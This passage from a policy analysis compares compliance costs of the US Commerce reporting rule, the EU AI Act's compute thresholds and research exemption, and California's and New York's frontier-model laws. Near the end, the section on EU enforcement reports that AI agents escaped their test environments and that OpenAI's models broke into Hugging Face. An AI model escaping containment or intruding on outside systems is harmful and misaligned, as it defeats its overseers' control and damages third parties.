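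This is convincing for small businesses, because the department's definition capped their revenue at $47 million a year, and a training run of 10^26 operations costs more than that in computing alone. Its definition of a small non-profit had no revenue cap and covered any independently owned and operated non-profit that does not dominate its field, which could include a wealthy private university. The department did not discuss universities in this part of the notice, presumably because none would have had to report.

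The argument would not work for the biological threshold, because many small organisations could afford a run of 10^23 operations. It costs about as much as employing one junior staff member for a year.

### Pricing the 5,000 hours

The department's estimate of 5,000 hours a year comes to 333 hours for each of 15 companies, or about 83 hours a quarter. One employee could do that work in roughly a sixth of a working year.

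BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours is a total for all respondents, and the lowest average it allows is 333 hours each. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents American businesses, mistakenly treats 333 hours as the most that BIS expected any respondent to need. The average would be higher if fewer companies had to report. For example, five companies would average 1,000 hours each.

The department did not convert the hours into dollars, but wages from another assessment can be used to estimate the cost. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that economists assessing new privacy rules in California used $42.67 an hour for compliance officers, $91.14 for software developers and $100.61 for lawyers. At $100 an hour, near the top of that range, each company would spend about $33,000 a year and all 15 together $500,000. The paper also cites a contract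 rate of $395 an hour for front-end engineers, which would raise the cost to about $132,000 per company.

The cost of the training run itself depends on rental prices. Suppose a developer rents H100s at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of $1.80 an hour, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, as in the university calculations above. Each chip then performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour.

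10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million GPU hours, or about $125 million

10^23 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69,000 GPU hours, or about $125,000

The same $33,000 of paperwork adds 0.03% to the cost of the larger run and 27% to the cost of the smaller one. Both percentages would halve if chips cost $3.60 an hour, and Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for the larger run would multiply both by roughly 1.8. In either case, the smaller run's percentage would still be about a thousand times the larger run's, because the paperwork is treated as a fixed cost.

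That treatment probably overstates the burden on a real project of 10^23 operations, because a small research group has fewer people to consult and fewer safety tests to describe than a technology company. But even if the group needed only a quarter of the hours, reporting would add about 7% to its computing bill. A university would have trouble recovering this from a federal grant, given the cap on administrative costs.

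### The industry's objections

Three business groups told BIS that 333 hours was too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce based its objection on a survey of its members. It said each report would involve the staff who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them, and forecast customers' demand for compute, as well as the lawyers who support them. Split evenly among those five groups, 83 hours a quarter gives each about two working days. That seems short for a first report on security measures and red-team results, though it may be enough for later updates.

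The trade association CCIA wrote in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) that the estimate "vastly underestimates" the work. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) made the same point based on its members' experience and added that quarterly reports might especially burden start-ups. Rinehart reports that TechNet, another trade group, also objected.

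None of the three comments gives its own estimate of the hours. The commenting organizations' members would have borne the cost, which gave them a reason to call it high. But they also knew the work better than BIS did, and some may have answered the January survey. The official figure may well have been too low, but the comments don't show whether the true figure was two or ten times as high.

The accuracy of the official estimate hardly matters for the companies concerned. Ten times the official hours per company would cost about $333,000 a year, or 0.27% of the computing bill for one run of 10^26 operations. Reaching 1% of that bill would take 12,500 hours, the full-time work of about six people. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from an advocacy group that supported the rule, describes compliance costs as minimal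 relative to the cost of developing large models or running clusters. That could be true even if the business groups are right about the hours.

Industry groups asked for modest changes. The Chamber asked for annual reports, while CCIA and SIIA would have accepted reports every six months. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. Reporting annually instead of quarterly would probably not cut the work by three-quarters, because a company would have to describe the same models and security measures each time. A training run of several months could also have started and finished between annual reports. MIRI wanted BIS to match the reporting interval to the typical length of large training runs.

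Both supporters and opponents of the rule raised security concerns. BIS planned to receive notices by email. SIIA warned that a company might encrypt an attachment and then email the password separately, so anyone who broke into the inbox would have both. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. The Chamber and CCIA wanted an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests, although the department had already promised confidentiality.

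### Open-source projects

Open-source projects posed a different problem because it was unclear who should file. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), pointed out that BIS would ask who owned and possessed a model's weights. A project whose contributors work informally in several countries may have no clear owner, and anyone can hold a copy of published weights. The centre feared that such questions would discourage people from contributing. It also wanted thresholds based on a model's performance instead of compute.

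Mozilla gave the example of an American who volunteers on a project that later crosses the threshold. The volunteer may not know who started the project or what work is planned next. Mozilla also said that individuals, non-profits and research institutions may be unfamiliar with BIS and unable to pay for an analysis of its rules. It asked when an idea becomes a "planned" activity, since a start-up may discuss a training run it has no money for.

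These cases would be rare at 10^26 operations, because a run that size needs about $125 million worth of computing, and the organisation supplying it would be the obvious one to file. The proposal counted fine-tuning as training, but the reporting duty applied to a training run above the threshold, and fine-tuning an existing model takes far less compute. On a plain reading, a volunteer who fine-tuned a very large model would therefore have had nothing to report. However, CCIA found the definition of a training run unclear and asked BIS to list the activities that did not count.

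A list of that kind would have cost the department little and saved legal fees for organisations far below the threshold. If a university paid a lawyer $100 an hour for ten hours to confirm that it had nothing to report, it would spend $1,000. If five hundred universities did the same, they would spend $500,000 in total, which equals the department's estimate for only the organisations that would file.

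The ownership problem would become serious at a lower threshold, because academic consortia can raise the $125,000 for a run of 10^23 operations and their members may belong to several institutions that share no compliance office.

### Asking chatbots for a better estimate

Rinehart tried to improve on the official figure in an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers at a company covered by the rule and estimate the hours needed. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140.

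Rinehart concludes from these answers, and others about California's privacy rules, that official estimates are probably too low. The answers about the Commerce rule do not support this well. One is below the official 333 hours and another is only 14% above it, so the conclusion depends largely on the third. The chatbots had no records of how long companies had spent on similar reports, and their answers differed by a factor of four, which suggests that they were guessing. Rinehart calls the chatbots' estimates "heroic" and offers them as a rough check.

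The article also includes a dollar estimate from Peko Wan, the chief executive of Pundi X, a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency payments. Wan told the trade publication PYMNTS that the rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Rinehart does not explain how Wan arrived at these figures. At $100 an hour, they would correspond to 17 to 24 times the official estimate of hours.

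The table compares all of these estimates with the cost of the two training runs.

| Estimate | Hours a year | Cost a year | Share of a 10^26 run | Share of a 10^23 run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (Rinehart) | 280 | $28,000 | 0.02% | 22% |
| Commerce, 15 companies | 333 | $33,000 | 0.03% | 27% |
| Grok (Rinehart) | 380 | $38,000 | 0.03% | 30% |
| Commerce, 5 companies | 1,000 | $100,000 | 0.08% | 80% |
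| Claude (Rinehart) | 1,140 | $114,000 | 0.09% | 91% |
| Wan, lower figure | Not given | $570,000 | 0.46% | 456% |
| Wan, higher figure | Not given | $815,500 | 0.65% | 652% |

Even the highest estimate of the reporting cost is below 1% of the computing cost of a run the rule would have covered. For a run of 10^23 operations, reporting could be a nuisance or could cost several times as much as the research computing, depending on the estimate.

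### How far to trust burden hours

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires US agencies to estimate how long their forms take to complete. In *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 50 largest estimates at each of four agencies: the tax service and the departments of agriculture, health and transportation. The review did not cover the Commerce Department.

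The agencies generally worked from existing data, such as past responses, and relied on staff judgment where they had none. The White House budget office requires agencies to convert the hours into dollars, but they did not do so in 76 of the 200 cases, and the office approved all 76. GAO also found arithmetic errors that the agencies' own reviews had missed. One estimate was as much as $270 million too low, and another was more than 12 million hours too high.

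These mistakes show that reviewers can miss a large error in an official figure, even after several reviews. The mistakes went in both directions, so they are not evidence that agencies usually underestimate. The Commerce estimate had some of the same weaknesses. The department gave no dollar cost and did not explain how it reached 5,000 hours. It also planned to collect the reports under an existing approval for its industry surveys, and considered the extra hours too few to require changing that approval's overall estimate.

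Public comments are supposed to correct such figures. GAO found that agencies consulted people beyond the required public notice in 113 of the 200 cases, but only six of those consultations concerned the estimated hours. The Niskanen Center (2025), a think tank, argues that the law's public comment process rarely works and causes such long delays that agencies put off or abandon useful surveys. BIS received comments on its hours, but to use them it would have needed the companies' own time records, which the three business groups did not supply.

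### After the executive order

The proposal was still not final when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports, but the department still included the rule under "Final Rule Stage" in its spring 2025 list of planned regulations, which is reproduced in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The listing is weak evidence that the department meant to finish the rule, because the same part of the list includes a plan to rescind another Biden-era AI rule.

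By then, companies had answered only the January 2024 survey. Their response times would have been the best available basis for an estimate, but the department did not include them in its proposal.

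## The EU AI Act: three levels of duty and an exemption for research

The European Union's rules for AI models have applied since August 2025, and they start at an amount of compute that a university cluster can reach in days. An academic group that releases a language model in Europe therefore has to work out which of the AI Act's three levels of duty it falls under and whether the research exemption covers it.

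### What each level requires

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other developers can build into many products. These abilities are hard to test, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a simpler criterion. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

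| Training compute | Duties |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^23 | Normally none for the model itself |
| Above 10^23, general-purpose | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data and, for developers outside the EU, a representative inside it |
| Above 10^25, presumed systemic risk | All of these, plus notification, model evaluation, continuous risk assessment and mitigation, reports of serious incidents, and cybersecurity |

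The lower threshold is only an indication. A model below it can count as general-purpose in exceptional cases, and many models above it do not. The Commission gives examples of models trained with 10^24 operations that don't count because they do one kind of task, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or modelling the weather. This matters to universities because much of their large-scale computing trains specialised scientific models. Under the EU guidelines, a model that only predicted the shapes of proteins would probably carry no duties, even if its training used ten times the computation set as the threshold for biological models in the revoked US order.

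The Commission also raised the threshold from the consultation draft's 10^22 partly out of concern for academic work. The draft's reference examples included several models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research. The Commission later removed them because it decided they did not represent what the Act should cover.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the whole EU market. The developer must estimate the compute before the main training run begins and, if the estimate is under the threshold, keep tracking the total as the work goes on. The notification is short and consists of the number of operations, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer calculated it.

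The other duties at this level cost more because they last as long as the model does. The Commission treats all of a developer's later versions of a model as the same model, so the developer can update one set of documents but must keep assessing the risks. It must also report incidents, including serious security breaches such as the theft of the model's weights.

The Commission can also place a smaller model at the highest level by formal decision. The developer must then wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU regime covers more models and a wider set of harms than any current US state law.

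### Contesting the 10^25 presumption

A developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. It sends the argument with its notification and carries the burden of proof, which usually means showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models at that time. The main evidence is benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises including details of the model's size, data and training methods. Safeguards do not help the argument, because the Commission holds that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to control.

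If the Commission intends to reject the argument, it sends the developer a draft decision and hears the developer's response. All the duties apply until the developer learns that the Commission has accepted its argument, and they can return if the facts change.

The presumption becomes easier to rebut as the frontier advances, because the comparison is with the current frontier. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, put GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) and counted very few commercial models above 10^25. A university model of that size would have been close to the frontier then and would be far behind it now. Its developers would have a good case for rebuttal, but they would have to assemble the evidence while doing the risk assessment they hoped to avoid.

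### The one-third rule

Most academics who train models adapt existing ones, and so do many European companies. A Commission spokesperson made this point in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, adding that companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened".

Under the Commission's relative limit, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original figure is unknown and the modifier cannot estimate it, the limit is fixed at a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk.

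For a model known to have been trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, the limit is 2 × 10^24, which a laboratory with 32 H100s would need about five years to reach. If nobody could estimate the original compute, the limit would be 3.3 × 10^22, and the same laboratory would reach it in a month. Developers can spare the people who build on their model this lower limit by publishing the model's size and the amount of training data, which are enough to estimate the compute.

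A modifier who passes the limit has to document only the modification and the data used for it, unless the model has systemic risk. In that case, the modifier takes on the full set of duties for the new version. The Commission expects few modifications to pass the limit at present.

### What the research exemption covers

The Act exempts certain models and activities, not universities as institutions. *Article 2*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu as amended in 2026, excludes AI models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. It also excludes any research, testing or development on a model before it reaches the market or goes into service, except testing in real-world conditions.

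Both exclusions depend on what people do with the model. A company's research laboratory can rely on them, and a university can lose them.

A university that trains a model, experiments on it and publishes only papers about it has no duties under the Act, however large the model is. If the university plans to release a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the Commission may expect to be notified before training is complete.

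Publishing the model itself can end the exemption. If people in the EU can download the model, the Commission counts its first upload to a public repository as placing it on the market, and the Act applies even if the download is free. The exclusion for work before release then no longer applies to that model. The sole-purpose exclusion is also hard to claim, because anyone can build a product with the model. According to the Act's preamble, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the exclusions exist to respect the freedom of science and cover product-oriented research only until the product reaches the market.

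Under the Act, supplying a model counts only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity", and a public university that gives its model away could still argue that it is not engaged in one. The Commission does not distinguish commercial from academic developers in its examples of uploading, and it leaves individual cases to be assessed separately. An academic group may therefore need legal advice before it releases a model, even if the advice is that it does not have to do anything.

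Academic consortia also have to decide who is responsible, a problem that open-source groups raised in their comments on the Commerce Department's proposal. The Commission usually considers the coordinator responsible, though it may sometimes be the consortium itself.

### Relief for open-source models

A group that publishes its model openly can avoid much of the paperwork without relying on the research exemption. For models under a free and open-source licence, the Act waives the requirements to prepare technical documentation, provide information to companies that build on the model, and appoint an EU representative. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because a published model does not reveal what data went into it or whether its developer respected copyright.

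To qualify, the developer must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model, and must publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The developer cannot charge for the model, even if academics get it free, but can sell optional support. The licence may contain narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate and do not single out particular groups of users.

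A research-only licence would strengthen a university's claim that its model exists solely for research, but the Commission lists such licences among those that do not qualify for open-source relief. A university that chose one and then failed to convince the Commission of its research purpose would owe the full documentation. A permissive licence weakens the research claim but leaves only two duties, so it looks like the safer choice for an academic group that wants others to use its model.

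None of the exemptions for open-source models apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk, so an open model above that threshold has the same duties as a closed one unless its developer rebuts the presumption.

### Apertus: a public model in the middle level

Academic developers have already trained a model more than halfway to that point. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe a set of open language models built mainly by two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre. The largest has 70 billion parameters. The team trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, using up to 4,096 GPUs. The usual formula gives

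6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

The smaller version has 8 billion parameters, and its training compute comes to about 7 × 10^23 floating-point operations. Both models belong in the middle level. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, and even a figure 30% higher would leave the large model at 8.2 × 10^24, below the threshold for systemic risk.

The Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, including those based outside the EU, such as the Swiss team behind Apertus. The team published the model's weights, training code, intermediate versions and data-preparation scripts under permissive licences. If those licences meet the Commission's conditions, the team needs only a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and does not have to appoint a representative in the EU.

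The team designed its data filtering to comply with the Act. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. The team applied the January 2025 version of these instructions to pages collected in earlier years, so it also excluded pages whose owners had objected only after collection. It also removed personal information and toxic text, and for the later stages of training it dropped data whose licences were too restrictive.

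To keep the model from reproducing its sources word for word, the team trained it with a variant of the "Goldfish" method, which leaves some tokens out of the calculation used to correct the model. In tests, the model did not reproduce passages verbatim even after training on them 128 times. The Act requires developers to respect copyright holders' opt-outs. The team did this strictly by applying new opt-outs to old data, and the published scripts give far more detail than a summary would.

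The researchers who prepared the data did most of this work. Its cost is hard to separate from that of ordinary data preparation, since any team filters its training text. The project also had advisers from Vischer, a Swiss law firm, but smaller academic groups may have no such help. The team reports that Apertus rivalled or beat comparable open models on multilingual benchmarks despite the restrictions.

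A successor to Apertus could face much heavier duties. It would reach 10^25 operations with about 111 billion parameters and the same training data, or with 70 billion parameters and 24 trillion tokens. At the 2024 rental price used earlier, the computing would cost about $12.5 million, compared with $7.9 million for Apertus. With that 60% increase in compute, the team would lose its open-source relief and take on duties of notification, evaluation, incident reporting and security, or it would have to persuade the Commission that its model was well behind the frontier.

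### Estimates of what compliance costs

The Future Society published its estimate in December 2023, while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the Act. It estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's draft rules for these models, which it considered the most demanding version under discussion. It used public information and interviews at AI companies and evaluation organisations, and described its calculations as back-of-the-envelope.

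For internal evaluation, they assumed five extra employees working for three months at San Francisco salaries, and a third more time for every tenfold increase in compute. They based the price of outside evaluation partly on similar checks on cars and medical devices, and assumed the model would fail its first evaluation and need a second. For documentation and quality management, they used a flat €360,000 from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the Act.

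| Training compute | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €508,000 | €161,000 | €360,000 | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

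Compliance costs rise by about 70% when compute rises a hundredfold, so they are mostly fixed. The Future Society called the costs negligible and used this result to recommend stricter rules from 10^24 operations upward.

That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as the investment. The estimate includes the purchase of chips and other hardware, plus a year's salaries. It puts salaries at €41.4 million for every size of model, a figure derived from half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. At 10^24 operations, salaries make up more than two-thirds of the investment, and few university groups or start-ups have a payroll that large. If a developer rents its chips, the computing for a run of that size costs about $1.25 million, and €824,000 in compliance costs would add at least two-thirds to the bill. At 10^25 operations, compliance would add roughly 8%.

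Several of the assumptions raise the cost estimates. San Francisco salaries are usually two to three times those in the EU, according to the paper, so the internal evaluation for a model trained with 10^24 operations might cost a European developer €120,000 to €180,000. A developer that passed its first outside evaluation would also pay less.

The differences between the draft and the final Act matter more than either point. The final Act requires no risk evaluation or quality management system for models trained with less than 10^25 operations, so the estimate is much too high for a model like Apertus. Above 10^25, the estimate may be too low. It covers evaluation and paperwork before release, but it does not list cybersecurity or incident reporting separately, or allow for risk assessment that continues for years. On the other hand, CSIS notes that the Act's text does not require outside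 evaluation.

Technical documentation is the part of the estimate most relevant to the middle level. The Commission's 2021 assessment put its cost at €20,000 to €30,000 for a high-risk AI system, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as medical devices. If a general-purpose model needed the same documentation, €30,000 would be about a quarter of the rental cost of a run of 10^23 operations, but only 0.4% of the cost of a run the size of Apertus. An open-source developer would not have to produce this documentation, but would still have to prepare the data summary and the copyright policy.

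### The Code of Practice

A company can lower its legal costs by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for meeting the Act's model duties. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the code, and may count their commitment to it in their favour when setting a fine. Companies that do not sign must explain their own measures, for example by comparing them with the code point by point, and can expect more requests for information.

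Signing the code of practice mainly saves a company from paying for its own legal analysis, so it should be worth most to small developers, though it does not prove compliance. A large company can more easily afford not to sign, and Meta refused to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A developer can also opt out of individual chapters and lose the benefits only for those.

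### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and their developers do not have to retrain them if retraining is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. Apertus appeared in September 2025, so it does not qualify for this grace period.

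*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission's AI Office could open formal proceedings against the two companies that month or in January. These would be the first proceedings under the Act's rules for AI models. During the summer, agents from both companies had escaped their test environments and reached outside organisations. In one case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

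These inquiries concern security failures, so they offer little evidence of how strictly the Commission will enforce the compute thresholds. But they may test the research exemption. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts the companies' testing outside the Act, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This matters to universities because the exclusion for testing before release also protects their experiments. A narrow reading aimed at two of the largest AI companies could also bring an academic group that studies hacking by AI agents under the Act.

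### What the 2026 amendments changed for small firms

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to reduce the burden of its rules on high-risk AI systems. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028 and acknowledged that late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment did not change the 10^25 threshold, the duties of model developers or the fines for breaking them, though the Commission can still adjust the threshold separately.

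The amendments extended several concessions for small businesses to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines these as companies that have outgrown the small-business category but employ fewer than 750 people, with turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. These companies get simpler documentation forms, quality requirements in proportion to their size, priority access to supervised test programmes, and lower limits on fines. The trade group ACT, which had called the high-risk rules disproportionate for small companies, welcomed the changes in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) but said gaps remained.

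Most of this relief does not apply to companies as model developers. Suppose a start-up with an annual turnover of €5 million releases a general-purpose model and breaks the rules. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover (€150,000) or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the start-up could be fined three times its annual turnover. Under the amended rules for AI systems, the lower limit would apply. The Commission would be unlikely to impose the maximum on such a small company, but the company's lawyers and investors have to consider it.

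Relief based on company size would do little for universities, since a large university has far more than 750 employees. They depend instead on the compute thresholds, the research exemption and open-source relief.

The Commission has informally promised to give particular consideration to developers that had not released a model with systemic risk before August 2025, so that they can reach the market in time.

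### Do the rules burden European entrants most?

One objection to the Act is that it handicaps the European companies it should help. Fixed compliance costs favour the leading American developers, which have much larger budgets. In The Future Society's figures, a developer at 10^25 operations spends six times as large a share of its investment on compliance as one at 10^26. As a share of the cost of rented computing alone, compliance comes to roughly 8% and 1% respectively, a similar gap. The American developers also had testing teams before the Act existed, while an entrant has to build one.

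Being based in the EU adds to the disadvantage. An American start-up can train a model with 10^25 operations, keep it off the EU market and have no duties under the Act. The model would also be well below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. A French or German start-up could hardly avoid the Act this way, because it would have to give up its home market.

Defenders of the Act can reply that every developer selling in the EU has the same duties, so American companies have no advantage over European ones when competing for European customers. Few European companies train models from scratch at this scale, and those that adapt existing models rarely reach the one-third limit. A company whose model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations can avoid most of the paperwork by publishing the model openly. A company just above that level can argue that its model is no longer among the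 most advanced, which should be easier for a new entrant than for the leading companies.

The objection is convincing for the fairly narrow group of companies that train closed models with somewhat more than 10^25 operations and rent their chips. Compliance could cost them about as much as employing several engineers, excluding security. The duties are much lighter below 10^25 operations, and the Commission could relieve companies above that threshold by raising it as the most advanced models are trained with more compute.

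## California and New York: compute thresholds joined to company revenue

A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has a few duties under California and New York law, and many more if its annual revenue is above $500 million. California adopted this design after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which included a limit based on training spending that was intended to protect small developers.

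### SB 1047 and its dollar limits

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. According to AGORA's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Developers would have made their own reasonable assessment of the cost, using average cloud prices at the start of training.

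A run of 10^26 operations costs about $125 million at the rental price and chip speed used for the Commerce rule, so the bill's $100 million limit would have exempted no additional developers. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million, a developer would have had to pass 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. The dollar limit would have exempted larger runs each year as computing got cheaper, whereas a threshold in operations alone exempts fewer organisations as prices fall.

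According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds starting in 2027, but the dollar limits would have risen only with inflation.

SB 1047 would have placed heavy duties on developers, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarises in its analysis of the later SB 53. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down. It would also have had to assess the model's dangers before release and hire an outside auditor. If the model caused harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a $100 million run, that is $10 million or $30 million.

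### What academics and start-ups objected to

Hardly any academics or start-ups could have trained a covered model, so they mostly objected to the bill's indirect effects. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in August 2024 that it would harm academic research, small companies and open-source development. Universities rely on models that large companies publish, and a company that feared liability might stop publishing them. An early version of the bill gave developers some reason for this fear. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it counted hazardous capabilities that a model would have only after outside experts had modified it.

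People who adapt published models had a more direct worry about SB 1047. As Orrick (2024) described the bill in July 2024, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model, whatever the cost. By August, legislators had added a $10 million cost threshold, according to the *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill.

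At 2024 prices the new limit changed almost nothing, because fine-tuning on that scale already cost between $21 million and $37.5 million. It would have started to protect people only after prices fell by more than half. It also didn't help large developers decide whether to publish a model, because they would still have had to consider what others might do with it.

Another amendment dealt with the complaint that nobody can prove a model is safe. The final bill required "reasonable care", a standard courts already apply in negligence cases. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that developers would not have to prove anything or prevent every harm. Some start-ups expected the rules to reach them eventually, but thezvi replied that legislators would have to pass another law to lower the dollar limits. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a question-and-answer page by supporters,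 also said that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have little or nothing new to do.

The supporters were right about direct costs. Kempner's whole cluster would need nearly six years to do $100 million worth of computing at $1.80 per chip-hour. Public universities had further protection because the bill applied to a "person". Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) notes that the definition listed only individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations. The bill could plausibly have harmed researchers indirectly by leaving them fewer published models to use, at least among the largest models, but this was never tested because the bill didn't take effect.

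Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His first objection was that it covered only the most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, instead attributes the veto to the burden on developers, and Newsom did also object to stringent standards for even basic functions. A lower threshold would have met his first objection but raised costs for the organisations that the dollar limits protected.

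### Two tiers above 10^26 operations

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the training-cost limit, the outside audits, the shutdown requirement and the duty to prevent harm. The law mostly requires companies to publish and report information. According to the committee's analysis, legislators softened the bill further before passing it by raising the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing audits planned for 2030.

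Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

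| Duty | Who has it | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Yes | No |
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it yearly | Revenue above $500 million | Yes | Yes |
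| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Revenue above $500 million | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Revenue above $500 million | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | Revenue above $500 million | Yes | No |
| Register and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Revenue above $500 million | No | Yes |

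Complying with the lower tier costs very little. The transparency report must include only the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Someone who knows the model could write this in a day, and a developer that already publishes a system card (a document describing a model and its tests) can put the information there. California's whistleblower rules also require either a yearly notice to safety staff or a permanent notice in the workplace.

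In the higher tier, a safety framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for catastrophic risks, secures unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and controls its own staff's use of its models. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any specific test. The company therefore decides how much testing to pay for. Because the state can fine the company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to promise less.

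For a company that already complies with California's law, complying with New York's adds much less cost than California's did. Morrison Foerster calls the required frameworks and transparency reports identical, so a company can write one set and publish it for both states. The wording differs slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and New York how it "handles" it, but Gluck doubts that this matters in practice. New York's extra costs come from registration, the regulator's charge, a second set of confidential summaries and a faster incident procedure.

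### Deadlines and penalties

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours, which can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, even if it isn't sure. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

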